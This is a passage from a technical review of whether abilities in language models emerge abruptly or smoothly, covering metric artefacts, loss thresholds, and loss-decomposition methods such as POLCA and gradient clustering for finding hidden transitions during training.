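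Small tests make the early part of the curve look even flatter. When p is 0.5, a model gets about one in a thousand ten-token answers right, so it has an 82% chance of scoring zero on a test of 200 questions.

One way to check for a shared p is to take the Lth root of the exact-match score. A score of 35% on ten-token answers corresponds to a p of 0.9. If the model also scores 90% on the short test at that checkpoint, and the two tests agree throughout training, there is no need to assume a second ability. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because real errors cluster. A model that gets every token right on 90% of the questions and every token wrong on the rest has an average p of 0.9, but its exact-match score is 90% instead of 35%. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens aren't independent and use the formula as an approximation.

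### The tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and LaMDA

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones after seeing two solved examples. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy showed the usual jump. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to produce the right answer. On this score, the models improved smoothly with size.

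With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L predicts.

Rescoring the same answers isolates the effect of the metric, since the models stay the same. However, four models can't show much about the shape of a curve, especially when the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next. Berti and colleagues also object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 is one token away from the right answer, 9724, but it is wrong by 7,000. They add that the plot with extra questions has a logarithmic accuracy axis, on which a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks gentle. Errors per token may well fall smoothly, as Schaeffer and colleagues claim, but that may not be what an evaluator wants to measure.

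The next test used published results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed signs of emergence. More than 92% of the cases that a researcher had labelled as emergent by hand used either exact string match or multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

The 92% is less striking if most BIG-Bench results use those two metrics anyway, although Schaeffer and colleagues note that many tasks have scores on several metrics. Berti and colleagues criticise the numerical test for emergence, which divides the total range of the scores by the typical change from one model to the next and requires a result above 100. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is only 8.5. The hand labels don't depend on this cut-off.

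The multiple-choice grade metric can create a jump even when the answer is a single token. Zhao writes accuracy in the general case as A = P(Z > τ), where Z is a continuous score for a question and τ is the threshold above which the answer counts as right. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the correct option from 49% to 51% changes the grade from 0 to 1. Accuracy jumps if most questions cross the threshold at about the same time, but it climbs gradually under the same metric if the questions vary widely in difficulty.

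To remove this effect, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. The jumps that LaMDA had shown under the multiple-choice grade metric disappeared.

Partial credit doesn't remove every jump, however. Berti and colleagues point out that Wei and colleagues had already found tasks where scores that give partial credit also rose sharply, including French–English translation and transcription into the phonetic alphabet.

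### How a smooth score can mislead

A continuous score can also improve when the ability being tested has not. Du and colleagues give an example of multiple-choice questions with four options, each correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. One that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 shouldn't count as progress on them.

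They argue that this may have happened in the LaMDA comparison. Its four tasks had two, two, four and five options, so if Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options, as Du and colleagues suspect, guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16. Only the largest model did better than guessing. The smooth curve would then include a long stretch in which the models were only approaching the score for guessing.

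The loss on the correct answer has a similar weakness. Suppose a model gives 1% to the correct answer and to each of three wrong ones, and later gives 4% to each. Its loss on the correct answer falls from 4.6 to 3.2 nats, but it still rates the correct answer no more likely than any of the wrong ones. Xia and colleagues found smooth improvement on nearly all BIG-Bench tasks when they measured the perplexity of correct options. Du and colleagues reply that the perplexity of incorrect options fell too, and that the two separated only towards the end of training.

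A better continuous score for a multiple-choice test is therefore the share of probability that the model gives the correct option, compared with the share that option would get from guessing.

### The bend at a loss of 2.2

Du and colleagues used such a score on checkpoints from their own training runs. On the examination questions in MMLU (English) and C-Eval (Chinese), accuracy and the probability of the correct option both rose above chance at a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score started to fall earlier, but it dropped below 0.75 only after the loss had fallen below 2.2.

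This is the most direct reply to the metric argument, and it comes from training runs. But the curves bend instead of jumping. Performance is flat until loss falls to 2.2 and then, in the researchers' words, "gradually climbs". The curves are also plotted against loss, which usually falls slowly late in training, so a short stretch of the plot can cover many tokens.

Du and colleagues rescored only the examination questions. They scored the two sets of mathematical word problems, whose curves bend at about the same loss, only by exact match. A worked solution takes many tokens, so p^L could still explain the flat stretch in those curves.

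The bend on the examination questions could also reflect the format of the answers. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of asking the same questions. In the letter format, the model sees options labelled A to D and predicts the right letter. In the cloze format, researchers insert each possible answer after the question and compare the probabilities the model gives them. During the training of OLMo-7B-0424, the cloze score on MMLU was above chance early, while the letter score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, then rose and overtook the cloze score.

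The model could therefore identify some of the correct answers well before it could pick the right letter. The late rise in its letter score is a real change, but it mainly shows when the model learned to use the format. Models in other runs can learn the format much later. *OLMoE* (2024) reports a letter score that began to rise at about a trillion tokens. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 1B scored 26.9% in the letter format after four trillion tokens, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

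A continuous score doesn't solve this problem, because a model that can't use the letters gives each of them about the same probability. But the format may not fully explain the bend. In the same runs, scores on RACE, a reading test with similar multiple-choice prompts, improved from the beginning. Du and colleagues suggest that the MMLU and C-Eval curves bend because those tests are harder. Testing the same checkpoints on the cloze version of MMLU would help separate the two explanations.

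A similar gap exists between recognising an answer and writing it. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tested the OLMo-2-7B checkpoint from 3.9 trillion tokens into training. The checkpoint ranked the correct form first on 53% of prompts but wrote it on only 17%. By a 50% criterion, it has the ability only when scored on ranking.

### When every step has to be right

Boaz Barak accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion that emergence is a mirage. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, he compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases steadily with practice, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. He argues that many real tasks are like the hurdle. A long chain of reasoning can fail because of one wrong step, so exact match measures what matters.

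In a 100-step task, raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of success from 37% to 90%. Someone who measured only single steps would see an improvement of less than one percentage point, even though the model had gone from usually failing the task to usually completing it. If the model can notice and correct its mistakes, the rise will be less steep, because a wrong step no longer ruins the answer.

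Barak also argues that knowing the loss in advance doesn't make the success rate predictable. To use p^L, researchers have to know which steps a task needs, and often they can't divide a task into simpler steps until someone has solved it.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, offer a partial solution to this problem. They also object to replacing the score people care about with a smoother one, so they still measure exact success, but more finely. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two are right, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts, then divides the number of right answers by the number of attempts to get the success rate. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would usually score zero on an ordinary test, but PassUntil can distinguish it from a model that never succeeds.

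"Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation" describes models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters whose success rates on several tasks followed exp(−cN^−α), where N is the number of parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues' model gives the same kind of curve. Results from the smaller models predicted that the largest would succeed in 5.987% of attempts at a set of programming problems, and it succeeded in 5.990%. On a task of guessing films from emojis, which others had cited as an example of emergence, the prediction was 0.31% and the result 0.26%. These results support the view that an apparent jump from zero can be part of a smooth curve whose earlier values were too small to detect.

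On five of eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns in the prompt, the success rate increasingly outpaced the formula as models grew. Hu and colleagues prove that multiplying the success rates of several steps can't cause this acceleration if each step follows the formula. The negative logarithm of the overall success rate is then a sum of terms like cN^−α. The terms that shrink fastest soon become negligible, so the slowest-improving step increasingly limits progress, and growth slows relative to the curve.

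They suggest instead that a model may contain several circuits that can each solve the task. A circuit that starts at a low level but improves quickly would eventually take over from the others. A curve based on two circuits fitted the data better, but it also had more adjustable constants, and each task had only 20 questions. The researchers call their test of this idea superficial. The p^L argument therefore explains much of the delay on these tasks, but not all of the shape of the curves. Even the accelerating curves were smooth, so a curve that p^L doesn't explain isn't necessarily abrupt.

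### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A plateau can also come from averaging over questions. If accuracy rises from 25% to 35% on the easier half of a test and falls from 25% to 15% on the harder half, overall accuracy stays at 25%. When accuracy later rises on both halves, the model appears to have suddenly started learning.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found this pattern across 56 models. They grouped the questions in each test by difficulty and measured the share of probability that the models gave to the correct option. As training compute increased, performance on the easiest questions rose, fell, and then rose again, while performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose. On MMLU, these trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easy questions began to rise for the second time, at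 about the point where overall accuracy began to rise sharply.

One of the hard questions is in which direction heat doesn't flow. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy", but smaller models gave it an average probability of only 18%, less than chance. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the word "doesn't" were "does". Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn to answer the question without the negation, and so get worse before they get better. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and falls again as models grow.

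Part of the pattern may come from how the questions were sorted. They were ranked by difficulty using the results of the models below the threshold, and the same models were then plotted. A group of questions chosen because those models did badly will tend to show a dip, even if some of the bad results were due to chance. Ranking the questions with half of the models and plotting the other half would show how much of the dip remains.

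When Wu and Lo plotted overall performance on their continuous score, results on a set of Persian questions improved smoothly, but MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply past the threshold. Their curves compare models with different total training compute, which combines model size and training data, rather than checkpoints from a single run. Opposing trends on easy and hard questions could also cancel out within a run, and an evaluator can check for this by plotting the two groups separately at each checkpoint.

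### Three meanings of "real"

Researchers who disagree about whether emergence is real often mean different things by "real". They may mean that the transition is sharp on a continuous metric, that it reflects a mechanism that forms quickly inside the network, or that it is mathematically discontinuous, with no intermediate values.

Most of the published dispute is about continuous metrics, and most of the evidence compares different models:

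| Evidence | Result on a continuous or finer score | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues, GPT-3 and LaMDA | Smooth | Model size |
| Hu and colleagues, PassUntil | Smooth, but accelerating on some tasks | Model size |
| Wu and Lo | Sharp on MMLU and arithmetic, smooth on Persian questions | Training compute, across models |
| Du and colleagues | A bend at a loss of about 2.2 | Training time, within runs |

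Newer studies of model size haven't settled the matter. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But the models came from many families, and if each family improves suddenly at a different size, the average over all of them will look gradual.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports the opposite result. Its models were trained on a small set of invented biographies mixed into a large amount of web text. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. A similar threshold appeared as model size increased. According to Berti and colleagues, both transitions remained when the researchers measured validation loss, so a pass-or-fail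 score didn't create them. However, these are thresholds in model size and data mixture, so they don't show that a given model learns the biographies suddenly during training. Berti and colleagues also cite evidence that results near such thresholds can split into two groups depending on the random seed, even on a continuous score.

The best evidence that some transitions are sharp over training time comes from two results described earlier, the abrupt drops in loss on single parity tasks and the jump in Pythia's probability of continuing a repeated sequence. Neither result depends on a pass-or-fail score. In their review, Barez and colleagues similarly conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases, but that researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in the losses on single examples during individual runs.

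Some scores look continuous but still contain a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that, in a tiny model trained on Shakespeare, the average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters along an S-curve, while the loss stayed smooth. The researchers treat this as evidence that the rise isn't a metric artefact, because word length isn't a pass-or-fail score. But they generated the text mainly by choosing the most likely character at each step. A small change in probability can change which character is most likely, and this changes the output everywhere that choice comes up. Measuring the probability of whole words would be a better test.

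None of this evidence shows a strict discontinuity. Training changes the weights in small steps, and a network's probabilities vary continuously with its weights, so smaller updates would fill in the values between two checkpoints. Even p^L is a continuous function of p. In physics, a first-order phase transition is a jump in an overall property, such as the density of water when it boils, but the jump is exact only in the limit of an infinitely large system. The Shakespeare paper cites a theoretical study by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel that describes grokking in a two-layer network as a first-order transition. It also cites Bahri and colleagues, who warn that "phase transition" is a metaphor when applied to deep learning in general.

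Schaeffer and colleagues and Du and colleagues measured only what the models produced, so their tests don't show whether a mechanism formed quickly. Even a continuous score can stay flat while a mechanism slowly develops, if the score improves only once all the mechanism's parts work together. Berti and colleagues agree with Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can establish emergence unless an internal mechanism that explains the behaviour has been identified. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, goes further, arguing that disputes about metrics and loss thresholds miss what emergence is, a property of the whole network that nobody can derive from its individual neurons. That may be right as philosophy, but it doesn't help to determine when an ability formed, since the property could arise quickly or slowly.

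Induction heads are the clearest case in language models where evidence from inside the network and a continuous score both show the change at the same point in training. Barez and colleagues note that for most other abilities, it is still unknown which changes in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism.

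## Splitting the loss without naming the abilities first

Tests can show when a model learns an ability only if someone thought to test for it. The 91 tasks in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* may miss many things that a model learns. Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities have the same problem, because they have no tests for the ones they don't expect.

Researchers can instead start from the records of the training run. If a model gets better at predicting two tokens for the same reason, its loss on both should fall at the same time. Researchers can therefore group tokens whose losses changed in similar ways, then look for what each group has in common. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) call this a bottom-up search, in contrast to a top-down search that starts with a named skill. They combine two ways of splitting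 the loss. Disaggregation replaces the average curve with curves for single tokens or groups of tokens. Decomposition divides each change in loss among the directions in which the weights moved.

### Grouping tokens by their loss curves

The simplest method sorts tokens by how their loss changed. *Rho-1* (2024) describes recording each token's loss after every billion tokens of training and fitting a straight line to those values. A fall of more than 0.2 puts the token in a "high to low" group, and a rise of more than 0.2 puts it in a "low to high" group. The rest count as staying low or high, depending on whether their final loss is below or above average. This shows which tokens the model learned or forgot but not when, so a token learned in the first tenth of the run can end up in the same group as one learned in the last tenth.

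Comparing whole curves shows the timing if the curves reflect the text and not chance. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tested this with five training runs of a 124-million-parameter model. They recorded the loss on a million tokens at 222 checkpoints per run. The loss on individual tokens often dropped or rose suddenly while the average fell smoothly. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to 99.93% of the other tokens' curves. For example, the model partly learned and then partly forgot the second half of "fastlane", a software tool's name that had already appeared in the passage, with similar peaks and dips in all five runs.

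Wang and colleagues sorted tokens by the learning times they had fitted to each curve. On average, their model learned tokens from books, papers and general web text first, mathematics and factual text later, and reasoning, question-answering and code last. It also learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens predictable from a few preceding words before those that needed a long context.

When the drops were aligned at their midpoints, the average drop had almost exactly the same shape in all seven kinds of text. In each kind, the typical size of a drop was within 5% of the overall figure, and the typical steepness was within 16%. So, at least on average, the shape of a drop doesn't distinguish code from prose, and a method that groups tokens by their loss curves has to rely mostly on timing.

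Clustering tokens only by when their loss drops can't separate two skills that the model learns at the same time. It also produces too many groups when predicting some tokens takes more than one skill. Suppose a model learns skill A at step 1,000 and skill B at step 3,000. The loss on tokens that need only one skill drops when the model learns that skill. If each skill helps separately, the loss on tokens that need both drops at both steps, so clustering gives three groups for two skills. Ten skills can give up to 1,023 groups, one for each combination.

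If the two skills help only together, the loss on tokens that need both drops only once, at step 3,000. Clustering then groups these tokens with those that need only B, and their curves don't show that they also need A. Wang and colleagues assume this when they explain their learning times, saying that the model learns a token at roughly the time it learns the last pattern needed to predict it.

Kangaslahti and colleagues found this kind of failure in a small transformer that they trained to add two three-digit numbers. To produce a digit of the answer, the model has to add the two digits in that place, and sometimes also a 1 carried from the place to the right. When the researchers clustered the loss curves of the answer digits, the groups largely matched the digits' places, and none isolated carrying. In the group that came closest, 51.4% of the tokens involved a carry. This is little better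 than a random selection of tens or hundreds digits, since 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits receive a carry when the numbers being added have random digits.

### Grouping tokens by their gradients

A token's gradient shows how its loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Two tokens should have similar gradients if the model uses the same weights to predict them, even if the tokens are different, and gradients with little in common if it uses different weights. Comparing gradients can therefore separate skills that the model learned at the same time.

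Michaud and colleagues built a method on this idea, which they call quanta discovery from gradients:

1. Choose tokens that the finished model predicts well.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on each token, and scale every gradient to the same length.
3. Measure the angle between each pair of gradients and convert it to a similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0.5 for gradients at right angles and 0 for opposite ones.
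4. Use spectral clustering to divide the tokens into a chosen number of groups, with high similarity inside each group and low similarity between groups.

Michaud and colleagues applied the clustering method to the smallest Pythia model, using 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with more than 90% probability, and asked for 400 clusters. One cluster contained the next number in various numerical sequences. The numbers differed, so the cluster seems to reflect the skill of counting on. In most clusters, however, the model predicted the same token every time. The researchers inspected these clusters by hand and found that the examples usually shared a reason for the prediction as well.

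The method puts each token in exactly one cluster. Michaud and colleagues say this is probably unrealistic, since most tokens in their own data appeared to be polygenic, meaning that several skills help predict them. Researchers also have to choose the number of clusters. The method takes a lot of computation, because 10,000 tokens make about 50 million pairs and each gradient has at least 19 million entries. And because it uses only the finished model, it doesn't show when the model learned to predict each group of tokens. Researchers could find this out by plotting each group's average loss across the checkpoints, but the groups would still leave out any skill the model was only beginning to learn when training ended.

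Grouping texts by meaning is a poor substitute for grouping them by gradient, though it would take much less computation. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of sentences in Meta's Llama 2-7B and found that the similarity of their embeddings, which roughly represents similarity of meaning, poorly predicted the similarity of their gradients.

A newer method replaces each token's gradient, which has one number per weight, with one number per attention head. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, sampled many slightly altered versions of a trained model's weights and measured how closely changes in each head went together with changes in the loss on each token. Having fewer numbers per token let them work with 780,000 tokens.

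Researchers found 510 clusters in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italics fell into different clusters. "Will", "must", "should" and "would" fell into the same cluster when they followed a subject. About half of the clusters matched features that other researchers had found in a larger Pythia model using sparse autoencoders, which identify recurring patterns in a network's internal activity.

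Each token still belongs to at most one cluster. Larger models produced fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, although they presumably have more skills. Gordon and colleagues suggest that measurements are noisier in larger models and that a larger model responds to more patterns at once, which blurs the boundaries between clusters.

Researchers can check such clusters more easily when they already know the right answer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) clustered prompts from four tasks, including arithmetic and sequence completion, without using the task labels. In all three models tested, no cluster mixed two tasks, although some mixed different versions of the same task. This result is encouraging, but four tasks chosen to be different are much easier to separate than the overlapping skills in ordinary text.

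### Loss Change Allocation

Loss curves give dates but confuse skills, and gradients from a finished model separate skills but have no dates. To get both, researchers can follow the gradients through training and work out which movements of the weights lowered the loss. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, did this for single weights and called the method Loss Change Allocation. For a small training step, the change in loss is approximately

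L(θₜ₊₁) − L(θₜ) ≈ Σ gᵢ Δθᵢ

θₜ stands for all the weights at step t, gᵢ is the gradient for weight i, and Δθᵢ is the change in that weight. Each term in the sum is one weight's share of the change in loss. If the loss rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in a weight, and the step lowers that weight by 0.02, its share is −0.01. A negative share means the weight's movement reduced the loss.

The formula assumes that the gradient stays constant during the step. To correct for this, Lan and colleagues averaged the gradients at the start, middle and end of each step, counting the middle one four times. They divided the step further if the sum of the shares still differed from the true change in loss by 0.001 or more. They also calculated every gradient over the whole training set, which made the method much slower than ordinary training.

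The tests used small image-recognition networks. In a typical step, barely more than half of the weights moved in a way that reduced the loss (50.7% in a ResNet trained with stochastic gradient descent). Most weights alternated between reducing the loss and raising it, so there was no fixed group of useful weights. Because progress comes from many weights moving together, a single weight is a poor unit for tracking an ability.

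### POLCA

Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation, or POLCA, is Kangaslahti and colleagues' version of the method. It calculates shares for single tokens instead of the whole dataset, and for directions instead of single weights. A direction b is a list with one number for every weight, scaled so that its length is 1. Moving along it changes many weights at once in fixed proportions. Between two checkpoints, the change in the loss on token x that comes from movement along b is approximately

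⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ × ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along b. If the weights moved 0.1, a token with a slope of −3 gets a loss change of −0.3 nats from this direction. A token with a slope of zero gets no change from it, even if its loss fell at the same time for another reason.

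This can handle tokens that need two skills. If learning skill A moves the weights mainly along one direction and learning skill B mainly along another, a token that needs both will behave like the A tokens along the first direction and like the B tokens along the second. Clustering the tokens separately along each direction then gives one group per skill, and the token belongs to both groups.

Kangaslahti and colleagues choose the method's set of directions using the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. At regular checkpoints, the researchers find the sharpest direction at right angles to all those already chosen and add it to the set. They do this without building the whole table, which would have about 90 trillion entries for their addition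 model.

Weights often bounce back and forth along the sharpest directions without lasting progress. The researchers therefore discard any direction along which the average loss rises over the run.

Because the chosen directions are sharply curved, the slope may change a lot between two checkpoints. The researchers add a correction of ½λ(x, b)m², where m is the distance moved along b and λ(x, b) is the curvature of the token's loss in that direction. Calculating this curvature exactly for every token would take too long. They estimate it by multiplying the curvature for the whole dataset by a ratio: the change in the token's gradient along b divided by the change in the dataset's gradient along b. (The formula in the paper's main text has losses in place of gradients, but the derivation in its appendix shows that gradients are meant.)

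Under the approximation used in that derivation, the dataset's gradient along b changes by its curvature times m. The correction then reduces to half the change in the token's slope, multiplied by m. Adding this correction is the same as using the average of the token's slopes at the two checkpoints. The correction made little difference in the addition experiment.

Summing a token's changes along b up to each checkpoint gives its projected loss, a curve that starts at zero:

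L_b(x, t) = Σ POLCA(x, b, i) (summed over i < t)

For each direction, the researchers remove the tokens whose projected loss rises over the run, then cluster the remaining curves with HDBSCAN. This algorithm finds dense groups of similar curves and leaves out any that fit no group. The researchers set a minimum cluster size but don't have to choose the number of clusters in advance.

### Finding the carry in addition

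Kangaslahti and colleagues trained the addition model, which had about 9 million parameters, for 10,000 steps. They added a new direction every 200 steps, for a total of 50, and measured the changes in loss every 20 steps on the 5,000 digits of 1,250 answers. The first direction produced a cluster of thousands digits. The second produced a cluster in which 90% of the tokens involved a carry, although the researchers had not specified carrying in advance.

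They compared several methods by the purity of each method's best cluster, meaning the share of its tokens that involved a carry. They considered only clusters whose carries were mostly in the tens and hundreds places, because a carry into the thousands place only means that the answer starts with 1. They also counted the clusters with a "hidden" transition, meaning one after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

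| What the researchers clustered | Best purity for carrying | Clusters with a hidden transition |
|---|---|---|
| Loss curves | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss Change Allocation, 50 single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with the Hessian method's checkpoints in random order | 85.6% | 30.4% |
| POLCA without the curvature correction | 94.8% | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

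POLCA's best cluster contained about 74% of the carries, not counting tokens that HDBSCAN left out. Its next two clusters had purities of 94.6% and 90.3%, so the result doesn't depend on a single cluster.

The comparison with loss curves is somewhat uneven because POLCA clusters the tokens once for each direction, which gives it many more chances to produce a pure cluster. But Loss Change Allocation also had up to 50 chances and reached only 79.2%. The comparison with Loss Change Allocation depends on which weights the researchers chose, which were the 50 largest at the end of training.

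More surprisingly, random directions gave a purity of 90.2%, even though they carry no information about the loss surface. That is higher than the Hessian method with its checkpoints in random order. So finding the carry in this task doesn't require the Hessian directions, and differences of a few points between sets of directions probably mean little. The choice of directions matters much more for hidden transitions, where random directions gave only 3.1%.

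The way Kangaslahti and colleagues date transitions also creates a problem for the count of hidden ones. They use Chen and colleagues' formula to find the point of greatest acceleration, which they describe as the start of the transition. That is right for a rising score, but on a falling loss curve the greatest positive acceleration comes near the end of the drop, as it slows.

Suppose a token's loss at four evenly spaced checkpoints is 4, 4, 1 and 1. The formula gives −3 at the second checkpoint, where the drop begins, and +3 at the third, where it ends. Selecting the largest value therefore picks the third checkpoint. To find the start of the drop, the researchers would have to select the smallest value or negate the loss first.

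If the calculations follow the printed formula, a drop that began at step 900 and ended at step 1,100 would probably count as hidden, even though it started before the average loss levelled off. The 35.5% figure may therefore be too high. The same formula applies to every method in the table, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

The formula gives a date even for curves that have no transition, and 90% of the run came after step 1,000, so some of the late dates could be noise. Noise might have produced late dates for random directions too, so the low figure there is some reassurance. A stricter count would also require each drop to be larger than the curve's usual fluctuations.

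### Clusters in English text

Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps, or about 115 million tokens. They followed the loss on 12,600 tokens, with 200 steps between checkpoints, and used 30 directions. (The listed settings don't quite fit together, because 30 directions taken 750 steps apart would need 22,500 steps.)

Ordinary text has no ready-made labels like the carries in addition, so the researchers labelled the clusters afterwards. Software tagged each token and the three before it with their parts of speech. A cluster received a simple label if one or two tags covered at least 70% of its examples at one of these positions. The researchers then refined the labels by hand, using the ten examples closest to each cluster's centre. They discarded four directions because the average loss rose along them. Of the remaining 26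 directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label.

One cluster consisted of predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained appositives, which are noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". Another cluster, along the same direction as the appositives, contained similar noun phrases that weren't appositives, such as items in a list. At times, the projected loss of one of these last two clusters rose while the other's fell. This would happen if the model was learning to tell the two constructions apart and sometimes got better at predicting one while getting worse at the other.

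Clustering the ordinary loss curves revealed only one fairly simple skill, completing nouns made up of several tokens, and no transitions except very early in training. POLCA showed sudden changes later in training, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens was falling smoothly.

These results are weaker evidence than the addition experiment. A label based on parts of speech shows that the tokens in a cluster are grammatically alike, but not that the model uses one mechanism to predict them. The labelling also favours grammar, so a cluster of tokens that all depended on knowing some geography might get no simple label. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed skills for this reason. To test a label, researchers could write new sentences that fit it and check whether the projected losses on those sentences change at the same time as the cluster's.

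A projected loss can also change suddenly without a sudden change in what the model can do. If a token's loss falls by 1 nat along one direction and rises by 1 nat along another at the same time, the model's prediction stays the same. The ordinary loss curves of these clusters were smooth, so the sudden changes are evidence about how the weights moved. To show that an ability emerged at that point, researchers would still need to test the model's behaviour.

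### Cost and choice of directions

POLCA requires computing the slope of every token's loss along every direction at every checkpoint. The English experiment required about 26 million slopes for a model thousands of times smaller than the largest language models. Finding the Hessian directions takes further computation. For larger models, Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest using directions that take less computation to find, and they point out that purity fell only slightly when they tried alternatives. But with random directions, which take the least computation, the method missed nearly all the hidden transitions.

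The spacing of checkpoints is another obstacle. For most of a run, Pythia's are 1,000 steps apart, five times as far as in the English experiment. The approximation becomes less accurate as the weights move further between checkpoints, and having fewer points on each curve gives the clustering less information. Lan and colleagues sometimes had to divide a single training step to get accurate results, though they used much higher learning rates. Researchers who want to use POLCA on a large model would probably have to plan for it before training starts.

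A skill also may not correspond to one straight direction throughout training. Kangaslahti and colleagues say that several concepts may share a Hessian direction, and that directions that aren't at right angles to each other might separate them better. They consider the best choice of directions an open question. The method also uses only fifty directions in a space with about 9 million dimensions, so it could miss skills that the model learned by moving in other directions.

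Both models were small and trained briefly. The English model was trained on about a twentieth as much text as Olsson and colleagues' models had processed when induction heads began to form. So far, POLCA has recovered one known arithmetic skill and several plausible grammatical patterns. Whether it can find a more complex, unexpected ability is still unknown.

### Allowing several units per token

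A method from September 2026 allows a token to depend on several skills without choosing directions in advance. Minniti and colleagues, who cite POLCA as earlier work, trained a three-layer transformer to write numbers in English, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". For each word the model had to predict, they estimated how much a training update based on the whole dataset would reduce its loss. They did this for each layer and checkpoint, which gave a table P(e, t), where e is a prediction and t is a point in training. They then approximated each layer's table as a sum of separate units:

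P(e, t) ≈ Σ a_q(e) ρ_q(t)

The number a_q(e) is 1 if prediction e uses unit q and 0 if it doesn't. The curve ρ_q(t) shows when updates to that unit reduced the loss. A prediction can use several units, so the method doesn't need a separate group for every combination of skills.

The researchers added units one at a time and stopped at 13, because the next one would have removed less than 3% of the original error. The model learned three of these almost entirely before the first saved checkpoint, and the rest at various times between about steps 250 and 1,500. Nothing in the method required these changes to be sudden. The number of units depends on the cut-off, and a finer analysis used 22, so the method doesn't give a definite count of the skills the model had learned.

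To test the units, Minniti and colleagues used them to build a smaller replica of the model. The replica had 36% as many parameters and chose the same next word as the original 85% of the time. Its components responded only weakly to numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002, and the original model also made its largest errors on these numbers. So this kind of analysis can also point to a skill a model failed to learn properly.

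Number naming follows a short set of rules that the researchers knew in advance, so the units were much easier to interpret than they would be in ordinary text. Minniti and colleagues haven't applied the method to natural language, and they say future work on less structured tasks will have to check whether the same units appear in repeated runs.

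## Signs of separate transitions inside the network

A mechanism can form inside a network long before it improves any prediction, and splitting the loss into finer curves won't reveal it during that time. The clearest example is grokking, in which held-out accuracy jumps late in training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small network that showed grokking does addition, then looked for traces of that method earlier in the run. The method had been forming for most of the time that held-out accuracy was low.

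### Three phases beneath one jump

The network was a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the possible pairs, with weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the weights. It quickly learned the training pairs but did badly on the others until about epoch 10,000.

The finished network adds by rotation. It turns each number a into the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called a frequency, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the sines and cosines of the two numbers to get those of the sum of their angles. Its score for a candidate answer c is roughly a weighted sum, over several frequencies, of

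cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each term reaches its highest value, 1, when c is the right answer. A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some of the wrong ones. With k = 14, for example, an answer off by 8 gets 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they all have equal weight, the right answer gets a total of 5, and the answer off by 8 gets only 1.4.

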